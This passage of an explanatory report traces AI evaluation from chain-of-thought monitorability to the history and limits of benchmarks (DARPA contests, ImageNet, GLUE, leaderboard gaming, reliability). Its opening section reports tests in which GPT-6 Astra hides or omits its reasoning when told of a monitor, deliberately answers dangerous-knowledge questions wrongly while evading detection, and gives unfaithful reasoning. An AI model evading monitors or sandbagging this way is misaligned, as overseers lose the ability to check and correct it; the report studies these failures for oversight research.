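OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced tests for monitorability and stated that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that reasoning models still struggled to control what they wrote in their chains of thought. This was reassuring because monitoring fails if a model can do the harmful task without writing out its reasoning, or can disguise what it writes.

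### GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and disclosed that it was better at both than earlier models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability". In the main tests, Astra performs a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question such as whether a hint changed Astra's answer or whether Astra cheated on a coding problem. The score depends on both how many real cases the monitor catches and how many innocent ones it clears, so a monitor that flags everything does not score well.

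A monitor that saw only the chain of thought scored lower on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most lengths of reasoning, mainly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes nothing. The gap narrowed for longer chains of thought but persisted in two of the tests. In those tests, a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave reasons that seemed unrelated to the change, much as Turpin and colleagues had found three years earlier. Monitors that saw only Astra's actions did better than they had with Sol. This was not always reassuring, because in one test both models leaked the same confidential figures and Astra hid them less skilfully.

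The UK AI Security Institute estimated that, without a chain of thought, Astra has an even chance of solving competition mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. It cautioned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

OpenAI also told its models to write their chains of thought in unusual ways, such as alternating capital and small letters. In chains of thought 750 to 1,250 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), Astra followed such instructions in 60.9% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. When told to think about anything except the question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the right answer.

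Astra's reasoning also changed when it was told about a monitor. OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy system, and a monitor that read only its chain of thought caught every successful attack. OpenAI then added a message saying that such a monitor was present, without asking Astra to hide anything. Astra wrote a much shorter chain of thought, and none at all for some successful attacks. The monitor caught far fewer of the successful attacks, while a monitor that also saw Astra's actions still caught them all.

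Actions reveal less when a model misbehaves by doing a job badly. In another test, OpenAI told the models to get questions about dangerous knowledge wrong on purpose and to avoid detection. A monitor reading the chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of Sol's.

The defence by Emmons and colleagues held up better on tasks for which Astra does need to write out its reasoning. OpenAI asked it to do a programming job while secretly solving a mathematics problem, chosen to take it at least 1,000 tokens. A monitor that could see both its reasoning and its actions detected the secret work every time, although the monitor had the advantage of being told to look for irrelevant mathematics. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. That group of tasks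 grows as models become able to do more without writing.

OpenAI released Astra because, in other tests, the model was more likely than Sol to respect safety and security restrictions, and because most of the evasion occurred only when the model was instructed to do it. This reasoning relies on how Astra behaved in tests, and chains of thought had been a way to check that behaviour.

Sources disagree about the cause of the decline. Fortune (2026) covered reports that Astra uses a looped design, which runs data through the same layers several times to allow more calculation between written words. The safety experts it interviewed worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the design and taking it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. OpenAI is quite confident that architecture does not explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought, which grew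 during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good answers. But according to Inc. Russia, an OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to Astra attributes the broader loss of transparency partly to architecture, along with training methods and efforts to cut computing costs. The decline has continued since, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's statement that the next version evades chain-of-thought monitoring even better in some tests.

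*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) collects reports of related difficulties from other developers. Google DeepMind called the monitorability of Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging compared to past models", though it found the model's reasoning still legible and informative. Anthropic has raised concerns about its most powerful models, the Mythos class, and found that Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control over its chain of thought than an earlier version.

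### What monitoring depends on

Davies and Bearman describe monitoring as a chain of five conditions and propose something for developers to report on each.

| Condition | How it can fail | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| The model needs written reasoning for complex tasks | It reasons internally instead | Details of the architecture, and access to the raw text, for qualified outsiders |
| People can read the text | It drifts into a private shorthand | A score for legibility |
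| The text is faithful | It justifies an answer already fixed, accompanies a different calculation, or carries a hidden code | Results of tests for each of these failures |
| A monitor catches harmful behaviour | The monitor is too weak, or the text misleads it | The share of harmful behaviour that escapes |
| The text adds to what actions reveal | Watching actions works just as well | Detection rates with and without the text |

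Faithfulness needs several tests because each detects a different failure. Hint experiments can reveal justifications written after the fact. Testers check whether a model uses its written reasoning by cutting or altering it and seeing whether the answers get worse. They look for a hidden code by rewording the reasoning without changing its meaning. If performance drops, the model was relying partly on the exact wording.

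Davies and Bearman audited OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and found that all three fully reported how much value reasoning adds to monitoring, but only partly reported on the other four conditions. The companies' methods differ too much to compare their results directly, and most of those results come from the companies' own tests.

In November 2026, Li, Ma and colleagues argued from two case studies that evidence for one condition does not count as evidence for the next (*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*).

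Li and colleagues had open-weight models look for security flaws in computer code. They gave a jury of three OpenAI models the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer, and asked whether each analysis was correct, partly correct or incorrect. For the main model, DeepSeek-14B, the jury was right 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have scored 53%. For example, the jury accepted a coherent but technically wrong explanation of how certain characters in a piece of text would make a program reserve too little memory. Two human reviewers rejected that explanation. An expert who received the same material agreed moderately well with the original human labels, so the material was usable and the errors came from the jury.

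The evidence that the reasoning was faithful is weaker. Suppressing an internal signal linked to spotting flaws changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while suppressing randomly chosen signals changed it in 5 to 11. This suggests the model used something related to what it wrote, but it doesn't establish that the whole chain of thought was faithful. The study shows more clearly that a monitor's failure doesn't prove the reasoning was unfaithful.

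The other study used false claims that an expert had endorsed a wrong answer. A monitor correctly identified whether the claim had swayed DeepSeek-14B in all 22 cases. But the monitor also had the correct answers, and a rule based only on the model's final answer would have done equally well. In Davies and Bearman's terms, the chain of thought added nothing to the output. Most of the chains of thought mentioned the expert, but seven attempts to locate the expert's influence inside the model failed. The influence may be spread across the network, or the methods may have been too limited, so whether the reasoning was faithful remains unknown.

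Li and colleagues propose that anyone who makes a claim about monitoring should state which property they are claiming and whether they have tested or only assumed each link between model and monitor. They apply this to a university that wants to know whether an AI tutor gives in to false appeals to authority. Their second study would justify using the monitor to flag answers swayed by such appeals in similar cases, but not showing students the chain of thought as an account of how the tutor reached its answer.

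## How did leaderboard scores become grounds for trust?

Anyone with the right answers can score a system on a test, even if its workings aren't readable. Individual projects had long tested their own programs, as the Stanford group did with MYCIN. In the late 1980s DARPA began to judge whole areas of AI research by shared tests, because it had no other dependable way to tell which projects were working.

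### DARPA's funding problem

From the 1960s, DARPA gave large grants to a few leading AI researchers and let them choose their own topics. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history that draws on 45 interviews, reports that DARPA's program managers often lacked the expertise to judge the results. At meetings, they instead watched the speaker and the other grantees for signs of nervousness. Researchers disagreed about what intelligence was, and they demonstrated their ideas on small puzzles, which did little to show that the ideas would work on harder problems. Speech recognition had an especially bad reputation. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, compared its attraction for funders to that of schemes for turning water into petrol.

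When DARPA resumed funding speech research in the mid-1980s, it had a small budget and wanted a measurable return. It adopted what became known as the common task framework, in which DARPA chose the task and teams competed to score highest on recordings that were new to their systems. The winner got the grant, and every team had to share its methods. Koch and Peterson credit the idea to Allen Sears, a program manager, while Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, credit Charles Wayne, who organised the first contest in 1987.

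That contest had two entrants. Carnegie Mellon University entered a system of hand-written rules, and the company BBN entered a hidden Markov model, which learns the probabilities of different sequences of sounds and words from recordings. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". BBN's model won narrowly. DARPA invited five more teams the following year, and the statistical approach won decisively.

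The best argument for benchmarks is that two contests settled whether rules or statistics transcribed more words correctly, after researchers had debated the two approaches for years without agreeing. Researchers knew the measure was crude, since it ignored meaning and counted trivial words the same as important ones. The contests did not show whether a statistical model understood language in any sense, but DARPA did not need to know that. One researcher complained that the tests were "like being in first grade again". Kenneth Church, a computational linguist, later recalled that people who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour.

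An earlier shared dataset came from Bell Labs, where Bill Highleyman and a colleague collected 1,800 handwritten letters and digits from 50 people in 1959. Highleyman mailed copies to other researchers on punch cards. One recipient, Woody Bledsoe, built his system using characters from 40 of the writers and tested it on characters from the other ten, where it misread about 60% of them. A later team reduced the error rate to 31.7% and found in an informal trial that people misread 15.7% of the characters. Fewer than twenty copies of the data may have existed. DARPA's speech data, by contrast, was distributed on CD-ROM from 1988, already divided into training and test sets.

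### What a score on unseen data supports

Freiesleben and Zezulka list four parts of a benchmark, and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from the 1990s, has them all:

- **A problem:** given a small grey image, name the digit from 0 to 9.
- **Split data:** 60,000 labelled images for training and 10,000 for testing.
- **A metric:** the share of test images that the model gets wrong.
- **A public ranking:** Yann LeCun, one of MNIST's creators, kept one on his website. In February 1999 it ran from 12% error for a simple formula to 0.7% for a combination of neural networks.

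The split matters because a model can get every training image right by memorising it, which shows nothing about the next image. On the test images, its score is

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the model, xᵢ a test image, yᵢ its correct label and n the number of test images, while ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. This is the empirical error. Users care about the expected error,

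R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

which is the average over all the images that the same source could supply. The test set stands to that larger population roughly as the people in an opinion poll stand to the electorate.

Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify inferring a model's performance on new cases from its test score. First, the test data must be independent of the model, so the model can't be trained on them. Second, the test cases must be independent draws from the same distribution as the new cases. Third, there must be enough test cases. The original collection behind MNIST failed the second condition because census employees had written the training digits and high-school students had written the test digits. MNIST's creators fixed this by mixing the two groups before splitting the data again.

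How much data is enough follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance that the two errors differ by t or more:

P(|R̂(f) − R(f)| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for t gives

t = √(ln(2/0.05) / 2n)

Researchers usually test ImageNet models on 50,000 images, and for n = 50,000 this comes to 0.0061. With 95% confidence, then, the expected error lies within about 0.6 percentage points of the measured one, in either direction. For the X-ray reader with 1,000 test scans the margin is 4.3 points. (Hoeffding's bound is cautious because it holds whatever the error rate. A calculation that uses the reader's 5% error gives about 1.4 points.)

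Testing many models on the same test set widens the margin of error surprisingly little. With k models, the chance that at least one estimate is badly off is at most k times as large as with one, so 2k replaces 2 in the formula. For 50,000 images, going from one model to 1,000 raises the margin from 0.6 points to about 1.0.

That calculation holds only if the researchers fix all 1,000 models before they look at any score. In practice they test a model, change it and test again on the same data, which a 1973 textbook by Richard Duda and Peter Hart called "training on the testing data". Hardt and Recht give an extreme example. Someone writes 1,000 programs that answer yes-or-no questions at random, keeps those that score above 50% on the test set, and combines their answers by majority vote. With 50,000 questions, the vote scores about 53% on the test set but would still get only half of new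 questions right. That three-point error is three times the margin for models fixed in advance.

Statisticians advised researchers to set test data aside until the end of their analysis, but machine learning researchers put theirs online, and popular test sets have since been used for tens of thousands of evaluations. The mathematical guarantee behind test scores did not cover this repeated use, so researchers needed experiments to find out whether scores on the most famous benchmarks still meant anything.

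### ImageNet

The ImageNet contest ran every year from 2010 to 2017. Entrants trained models on about 1.2 million labelled examples, then used them to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. A model could make five guesses per photograph, and the contest counted an error only if all five were wrong. The best error rate in 2011 was 25.8%.

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered AlexNet, the only neural network in the contest. Its error was 16.4%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, a gap too large to be explained by sampling error of a point or so. Koch and Peterson point out that the design closely resembled one LeCun had used in 1989. AlexNet differed mainly in scale. It had 60 million adjustable numbers, compared with about 10,000 in LeCun's network, and it ran on graphics chips built for video games. By 2014 nearly every entrant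 was using a neural network.

Dotan and Milli (2020), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, ask why this result changed so many minds, when neural networks from a Swiss laboratory had won four other vision contests in the previous sixteen months without a comparable effect. ImageNet's size is part of the answer. The best-known earlier contest had fewer than 20,000 images in 20 categories, and many researchers believed that a method that could master ImageNet would work elsewhere. They acted on that belief for years before anyone tested it systematically. In 2019, Simon Kornblith and colleagues did, and found that models with higher ImageNet accuracy also tended to do better on a dozen other image collections.

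The contest's organisers also wanted to know how well a person would do. Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 test images and got 5.1% wrong. A second person with less practice got 12% wrong on a smaller sample. In February 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft reported an error rate of 4.94% in a paper subtitled "Surpassing Human-Level Performance on ImageNet Classification". By December they had reached 3.57%.

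The February result was effectively a tie, because Microsoft's lead was 0.16 points and Karpathy's error rate, measured on 1,500 images, is uncertain by about a point either way. The December result was a clearer win, but over one well-practised person on an odd task. The 1,000 categories include 118 breeds of dog, which most people cannot tell apart and don't need to. Kaiming He and colleagues cautioned that their result did not show that machines see better than people in general.

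### GLUE and SuperGLUE

Language researchers wanted a similar benchmark. In April 2018 Alex Wang and colleagues released GLUE, which averages scores on nine tasks. In one, a model judges whether a sentence is grammatical. In others, it decides whether a film review is favourable, whether two questions mean the same thing, or whether one sentence follows from another. Nikita Nangia and Samuel Bowman estimated human performance by giving crowd workers brief training and taking their majority answer, which scored 87.1. By early July 2019 the best model scored 88.4.

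GLUE's creators had already published a harder successor, SuperGLUE, in May 2019. Its eight tasks include answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, picking the likelier cause of an event and working out whom a pronoun refers to. The human baseline was 89.8, and the strongest model tested at release scored nearly 20 points lower. Google's T5 came within a point of the baseline that October. Microsoft's DeBERTa passed it with a score of 90.3 in January 2021, about twenty months after SuperGLUE was published.

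In these announcements, "human-level" meant scoring at least as well as a comparison group made up mostly of crowd workers who had just learned the task. Nangia and Bowman called their estimate of human performance conservative. DeBERTa's lead was half a point on an average of eight scores, one of which came from only 146 test questions. The speed of improvement is much harder to dismiss, since models had closed a gap of nearly 20 points in under two years.

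### The iron rule and its price

By then a benchmark result had become the usual way to justify a new method. Moritz Hardt describes an "iron rule" of machine learning, under which an innovation counts if it beats the best existing score on a relevant benchmark, and how its inventor arrived at it hardly matters. Koch and Peterson report that such results became necessary, though not sufficient, for publication at the major conferences. A newcomer could persuade other researchers of an unfashionable idea by winning a contest, as the AlexNet team did.

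Hardt's essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, accepts most of the standard complaints about benchmarks but still defends them, calling them "the mistake that made machine learning". His main evidence is that rankings replicate. Researchers built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web data that matched ImageNet in size but was otherwise as different as they could make it. When they retrained the main model designs of the ImageNet years on it, the designs ranked in the same order. Accuracy figures do not carry over, even between similar datasets. So despite the reuse of test data, benchmarks were a sound guide to which method was better, but they were much less useful for predicting how often a model would be right on other data.

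Critics argue that this progress came at the expense of variety in research methods. Koch and Peterson searched about 90,000 papers from 1993 to 2018 and found that work on deep learning began growing rapidly in 2013 while work on rival approaches stagnated. They call the result an epistemic monoculture, by analogy with farms that grow a single crop. If success means beating the top score, the safest career move is to adjust the current best method slightly. Earlier papers often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, so a method could earn credit for learning from little data. Tables that list only accuracy largely replaced those plots.

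The abstract *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* describes a feedback loop. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, and large networks excelled at it. Those networks were opaque, so reviewers found them harder to judge in any other way, which made benchmarks even more important. The loss of readable rules thus helped make scores the main ground for trust.

The shift also changed who did well. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2026) followed more than 5,000 machine learning researchers over twenty years. Those who stayed close to their earlier topics published more, but after 2012 others cited their work less. Previously successful researchers were slower to adapt.

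None of this shows how much of the monoculture came from benchmarking and how much from neural networks working better. Koch and Peterson think no one can say whether a monoculture is a better or worse way to build knowledge. They treat AI as a serious challenge to the belief that science advances best when researchers set their own agenda.

Dotan and Milli argue that the contests were not neutral. ImageNet showed that neural networks are more accurate when data and computing power are plentiful. Concluding that they are better overall assumes that researchers should compare methods under those conditions, which favour large companies, use a great deal of energy and encourage mass collection of personal data. Judging methods by accuracy is also a value judgement. American law, for example, forbids lenders to reject people for being single, even if marital status would help predict who repays.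 This criticism does not cast doubt on the ten-point gap of 2012, but it does mean that treating the gap as what mattered was a choice.

### From choosing a method to trusting a product

DARPA could use a ranking to decide which approach to fund, and researchers could use it to decide which one to build on. Hardly anyone relied on the winning ImageNet model itself. Hardt and Recht note that when ImageNet data was used in real applications, it was often for pre-training, in which developers train a network on ImageNet and then retrain it for their own task. The score was evidence about a method, and anyone who built a product from that method still had to test the product.

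Large language models blurred this distinction, because the model on the leaderboard is often the one that companies sell. Hardt observes that chief executives now recite their models' scores on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, to shareholders. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) describes how central benchmarks have become to product releases and marketing. The European Union's AI Act also gives benchmarks a role in checking the accuracy of high-risk systems and in deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risks.

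A buyer needs to know more than a funder does. A hospital that wants software to transcribe its doctors' dictation can use a ranking to decide which system to try first, but the speakers in the test may not sound like its doctors. DARPA's speech data came from 630 native speakers of American English, and its makers left recordings of people with foreign accents off the disc. The hospital also needs to know what kinds of errors the software makes, because the benchmark counts a missing "no" in "no allergy to penicillin" the same as a missing "the".

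## What do high benchmark scores fail to show?

A hospital that buys dictation software because of its benchmark score assumes the software will do about as well on the hospital's own recordings. This assumption can fail even when the new data come from almost the same source as the test data.

### New photographs from the same source

For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a second ImageNet test set by repeating the steps behind the original. They took photographs uploaded to the same website, Flickr, in about the same years, and crowd workers again looked at grids of 48 images and ticked those that matched a label. When the researchers tested more than 60 existing models on 10,000 new images, accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 percentage points. Counting only each model's first guess, the top model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2% and AlexNet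 from 56.5% to 44.0%. The researchers equate the loss with about five years of progress.

They split the change in a model's error rate, L, into three parts:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

S and S′ are the old and new test sets, and D and D′ are the larger populations of images that they sample. L_D′ − L_S′ is the effect of chance in sampling the new test set, about one point in either direction for 10,000 images. L_S − L_D is the effect of reusing the old test set for a decade, during which researchers may have fitted their models to its images. L_D − L_D′ is any difference in difficulty between the two populations.

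Reuse was the obvious suspect. But the newest models came after the most rounds of tuning, so if reuse were to blame they should have lost the most, and they lost slightly less. Across all the models, accuracy on the new images closely followed a line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Each point gained on the old test therefore corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one, and the order of the models hardly changed. As Recht and colleagues point out, reusing the old test might still have inflated every model's score on it by the same amount. But their result rules out the worst possibility, that years of leaderboard gains applied only to one set of photographs.

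Accuracy depended heavily on how clear-cut the test images were. When the researchers used the images that the largest share of workers had selected, models scored 2.1 points higher than on the original test. When they instead matched the original's rate of agreement among workers, models scored 11.8 points lower. They had checked the labels in both sets by hand. The choice of images changed accuracy by 14 points, about the gap between the worst and best of nearly all the networks since AlexNet.

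In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of the drop to the matching step. Only about ten workers had judged each image, so the agreement rates were noisy, and some of the new photographs had reached high agreement by luck. They compare these photographs to fair coins that land heads ten times in a row and look rigged until someone flips them more. With 40 workers per image, agreement averaged 85.2% for the original photographs and 80.7% for the new ones. After they corrected for this bias, only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

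So the new test was harder than its makers intended, and the models were less fragile than they had seemed. That is limited comfort to a buyer, because even specialists trying to copy a test exactly made a harder one without noticing, and a hospital has no agreement rates for the cases its patients will bring. The replication weakens the case for using benchmark scores to forecast accuracy, since users could not expect 83% even on very similar pictures, but it supports using them to compare models, since the models that led on the old test also led on the new one.

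### The ability behind the score

A model can also score well without having the ability the test was designed to measure. MNLI, one of the nine tasks in GLUE, asks whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor." McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) pointed out in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* that a model could get this right without working out who paid whom, by answering yes whenever the first sentence contains every word of the second. The same rule gives the wrong answer when the first sentence is "The actor was paid by the judge."

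Training on MNLI favored the shortcut, which gave the right answer for 2,158 of the training examples and the wrong one for only 261. McCoy and colleagues therefore wrote HANS, a test of 30,000 sentence pairs in which this shortcut and two narrower versions of it work exactly half the time. They tested four models trained on MNLI. The strongest, Google's BERT, had scored 84% on MNLI's own test. All four were nearly always right on the pairs where the shortcuts work, but they mostly scored below 10% on the others, where guessing would have given 50%. BERT got every pair wrong in which the only change was to swap the subject and object.

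Three linguists averaged 97% on a sample of the sentences and crowd workers averaged 76%, so the sentences were not impossibly hard. Unlike the models, the crowd workers made about as many mistakes on one kind of pair as on the other.

The researchers then added 30,000 examples in the style of HANS to the training data. BERT then did very well on HANS, while its MNLI score rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%. The standard test alone would therefore have shown almost no difference between a model that relied on the shortcuts and one that mostly didn't. The fix was also incomplete. When the researchers left out passive sentences for which the right answer was yes, BERT got all of those wrong, probably because it had learned a new shortcut of answering no to any passive sentence.

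This is shortcut learning, in which a model learns a pattern that gives right answers on the available data instead of the intended skill. The classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them did the same. As with the asthma pattern, a high score on test data from the same source as the training data is no evidence against a shortcut.

Testing theorists treat this as a problem of construct validity. A construct is the ability a test's designers want to measure. A score is good evidence of that ability only if the test covers all of it and little else affects the result. MNLI fell short on both conditions, because few of its sentences required attention to word order and word overlap raised the score.

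Freiesleben and Zezulka examine ImageNet in the same way. They ask whether its problem captures the task of classifying images, whether its data cover the range of each category, and whether its metric reflects success. The categories come from a widely accepted database of English words, though too many of them are dogs. The labels are less satisfactory, because each photograph has only one, and by one estimate about a fifth could reasonably take several. Allowing five guesses makes up for this, but it also gives full marks to a model that labels a picture of a miniature schnauzer "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan". Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore draw wider conclusions only about how models rank against each other.

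Their conditions are harder to meet for language models, whose benchmarks are supposed to measure things like legal reasoning or a sense of morality. A law exam is informative for human candidates partly because examiners know roughly which abilities go together in people. Nobody has a tested theory of this for language models, and Freiesleben and Zezulka warn against simply giving them tests designed for humans.

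### Tests that lose their independence

The guarantee behind test scores depends on the model being independent of the test data, and every score that a developer sees and acts on weakens that independence. In contests such as those run by the company Kaggle, participants submit predictions repeatedly and see a new score each time. In the worst case, the error of those scores grows with the square root of the number of submissions. Blum and Hardt (2015) proposed a remedy for such contests in *The Ladder*.

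Under the Ladder, the organiser releases a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the participant sees the old score again. Someone who submits random variations then learns almost nothing, because the small differences between them never appear. The error is at most proportional to

(log k / n)^(1/3)

where k is the number of submissions and n the number of test cases. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the square root by 10 but this expression by only about 1.26. In a real Kaggle contest, however, little overfitting had occurred, and the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's method. Together with the ImageNet replication, this suggests that ordinary reuse does much less harm than the theory allows.

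Scoring each participant separately assumes that nobody has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the amount of test data an organiser needs under the Ladder grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds.

A team can improve its benchmark score by testing many models and reporting the best result, even if none is better than the others. In May 2015 the Chinese company Baidu reported an ImageNet error of 4.58%, lower than Google's 4.82%. ImageNet's organisers then announced that a Baidu team had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times in under six months, although the rules allowed two submissions a week. Baidu apologised, and the organisers asked the team not to take part for a year. On a test of 100,000 images, picking the best of 200 equally good models could lower the reported error by up to about 0.2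 points through luck alone, which is most of Baidu's 0.24-point lead.

On Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, visitors type any prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A formula turns the votes into ratings. Developers cannot simply memorise the test, because new prompts arrive every day. But Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied data on two million of these contests and found that a few large companies could test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

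Even if all 27 versions had been equally good, their ratings would have differed by chance. The highest of 27 such ratings is on average about two standard errors above the true value (a standard error is the typical size of a chance error). The versions probably differed in quality too, so part of the gain from choosing the highest-rated one would be real. Even so, Arena did not guarantee that customers could use the version on the leaderboard.

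Taking part in Arena also gave companies training data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test of similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model had become better at giving Arena's visitors what they ask for and prefer, which may not be what other users need. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes on Arena, and Arena's organisers disputed parts of the analysis.

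Contamination can happen unintentionally, because developers train language models on much of the public web, which may include a test's questions and answers. The model can then recall an answer instead of working it out. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) reports that the makers of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, therefore rejected questions that already appeared online. That protects a test only until people start posting its questions. Keeping most of the questions secret protects the test for longer, but outsiders then cannot check whether those questions are any good.

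In these cases, people or training data compromised the test. A different problem is that some recent models have searched for the answer key themselves.

### Failures too rare for the test to catch

Even a sound test with a perfect result leaves room for failures. Suppose a system gets through n independent trials without one, and let p be its chance of failing in any single trial. The probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce a clean run only 5% of the time:

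(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system has no failures in 300 trials, its failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three. At that rate, a million uses would produce 10,000 failures. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 300 trials are too few to establish that. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes three million trials without a failure, 60 times as many as the 50,000 images on which researchers usually test ImageNet models.

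The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, draws on older work about software to distinguish benchmark scores from reliability. A benchmark score summarises behaviour on selected tasks, while reliability is the probability of future use without failure under stated conditions. Suppose a model gets one letter in 1,000 and one tax calculation in 20 wrong. Someone who uses it for letters 99% of the time and tax calculations 1% of the time will see a failure in about 0.15% of uses. Someone who uses it equally for both will see a failure in about 2.6% of uses, or 17 times as often, even though the model and its benchmark score are the same.

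Benchmark scores depend partly on how much computing power the model gets. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI, an amount few customers would pay to have their own questions answered.

Testers also often choose questions because they expect a model to get them wrong. This is a good way to find faults, but a model's failure rate on these questions does not show how often ordinary users will run into those faults. Trials are not always independent, since a model's answer can depend on what came earlier in the conversation. Thirty questions in ten wordings each make 300 trials, but they provide less evidence than 300 unrelated questions.

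### Right once and right every time

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can answer a question correctly once and get it wrong the next time. Psychologists use the term "test-retest reliability" for agreement between repeated runs of the same test, and "parallel-forms reliability" for agreement between different versions of a test. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) applies both ideas to AI models by repeating a prompt unchanged and by altering details that should not matter. A model whose results vary a lot in these checks is unpredictable even on the benchmark itself.

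*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured whether models answer consistently across both repeated tries and small changes to a prompt. It has 544 prompts that most people would find easy, in groups of four close variants. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a group.

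Some of that drop is arithmetic. A model with a 97% chance of success on each of four independent tries will get all four right only 89% of the time. The drop still matters to anyone who wants to run a program with nobody there to notice a wrong answer and ask again. The same five models scored 100% when they needed only one success in several tries, so they could do the tasks but did not do them every time. Of the wrong answers across the benchmark, 73% involved visual perception, where more time to reason helped models much less than it did with text.

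Kelly and colleagues selected for weak spots. They kept an initial prompt only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and they wanted failures that people would find shocking. The 86% therefore doesn't estimate how models do on easy tasks in general.

Another benchmark, *EarthRecord* (2026), has questions about how land has changed over four decades of satellite images. *EarthRecord* tested each model three times on 226 of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 89% accuracy and answered 85% of the questions correctly all three times. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna averaged 40% but answered only 19% correctly all three times. Each of the six leading models got 11 to 28 questions right on some runs and wrong on others, most often questions that involved mapping. Better models were more consistent on this benchmark, but the single-run average still overstates how reliably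 all of them answer correctly.

### What a score still supports

Most of these problems distort the ranking of models less than they distort forecasts of how well a model will perform in use. If a test is somewhat too easy, or its photographs are unusually clear, every model scores higher, and the better ones usually stay ahead.

A ranking is reliable only if the gaps between scores are larger than the noise. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a contest with 160 entries to predict how the lives of 15-year-olds had turned out, including their school grades. When researchers repeatedly resampled the test data, the winning entry for grades changed more than half the time. Entrants must also compete under the same rules, and the complaint about Arena was that they did not.

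Benchmarks are also useful for detecting regressions, where a system gets worse at something it used to do well. MYCIN's builders reran their old cases after every change for this reason. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, thinks machine learning focuses far too much on leaderboards but would keep benchmarks for detecting regressions and for checking whether a finding holds outside the setting that produced it. If a model scores 92% on 10,000 questions before an update and 85% after it, something has gone wrong, even if 92% was never a good guide to how it would do for users. A steady score is weaker evidence that nothing has changed. BERT's MNLI score barely moved when its answers to the HANS pairs where the shortcuts fail went from mostly wrong to mostly right.

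## What does it prove that attackers found no failure?

A benchmark measures how a system does on cases collected in advance, but an attacker can choose each case and keep trying until the system fails. In adversarial search, testers act as the attacker. If they find no failure, the developer has a new reason to call the system safe, but the strength of that reason depends on how well they searched.

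### Small changes that alter the answer

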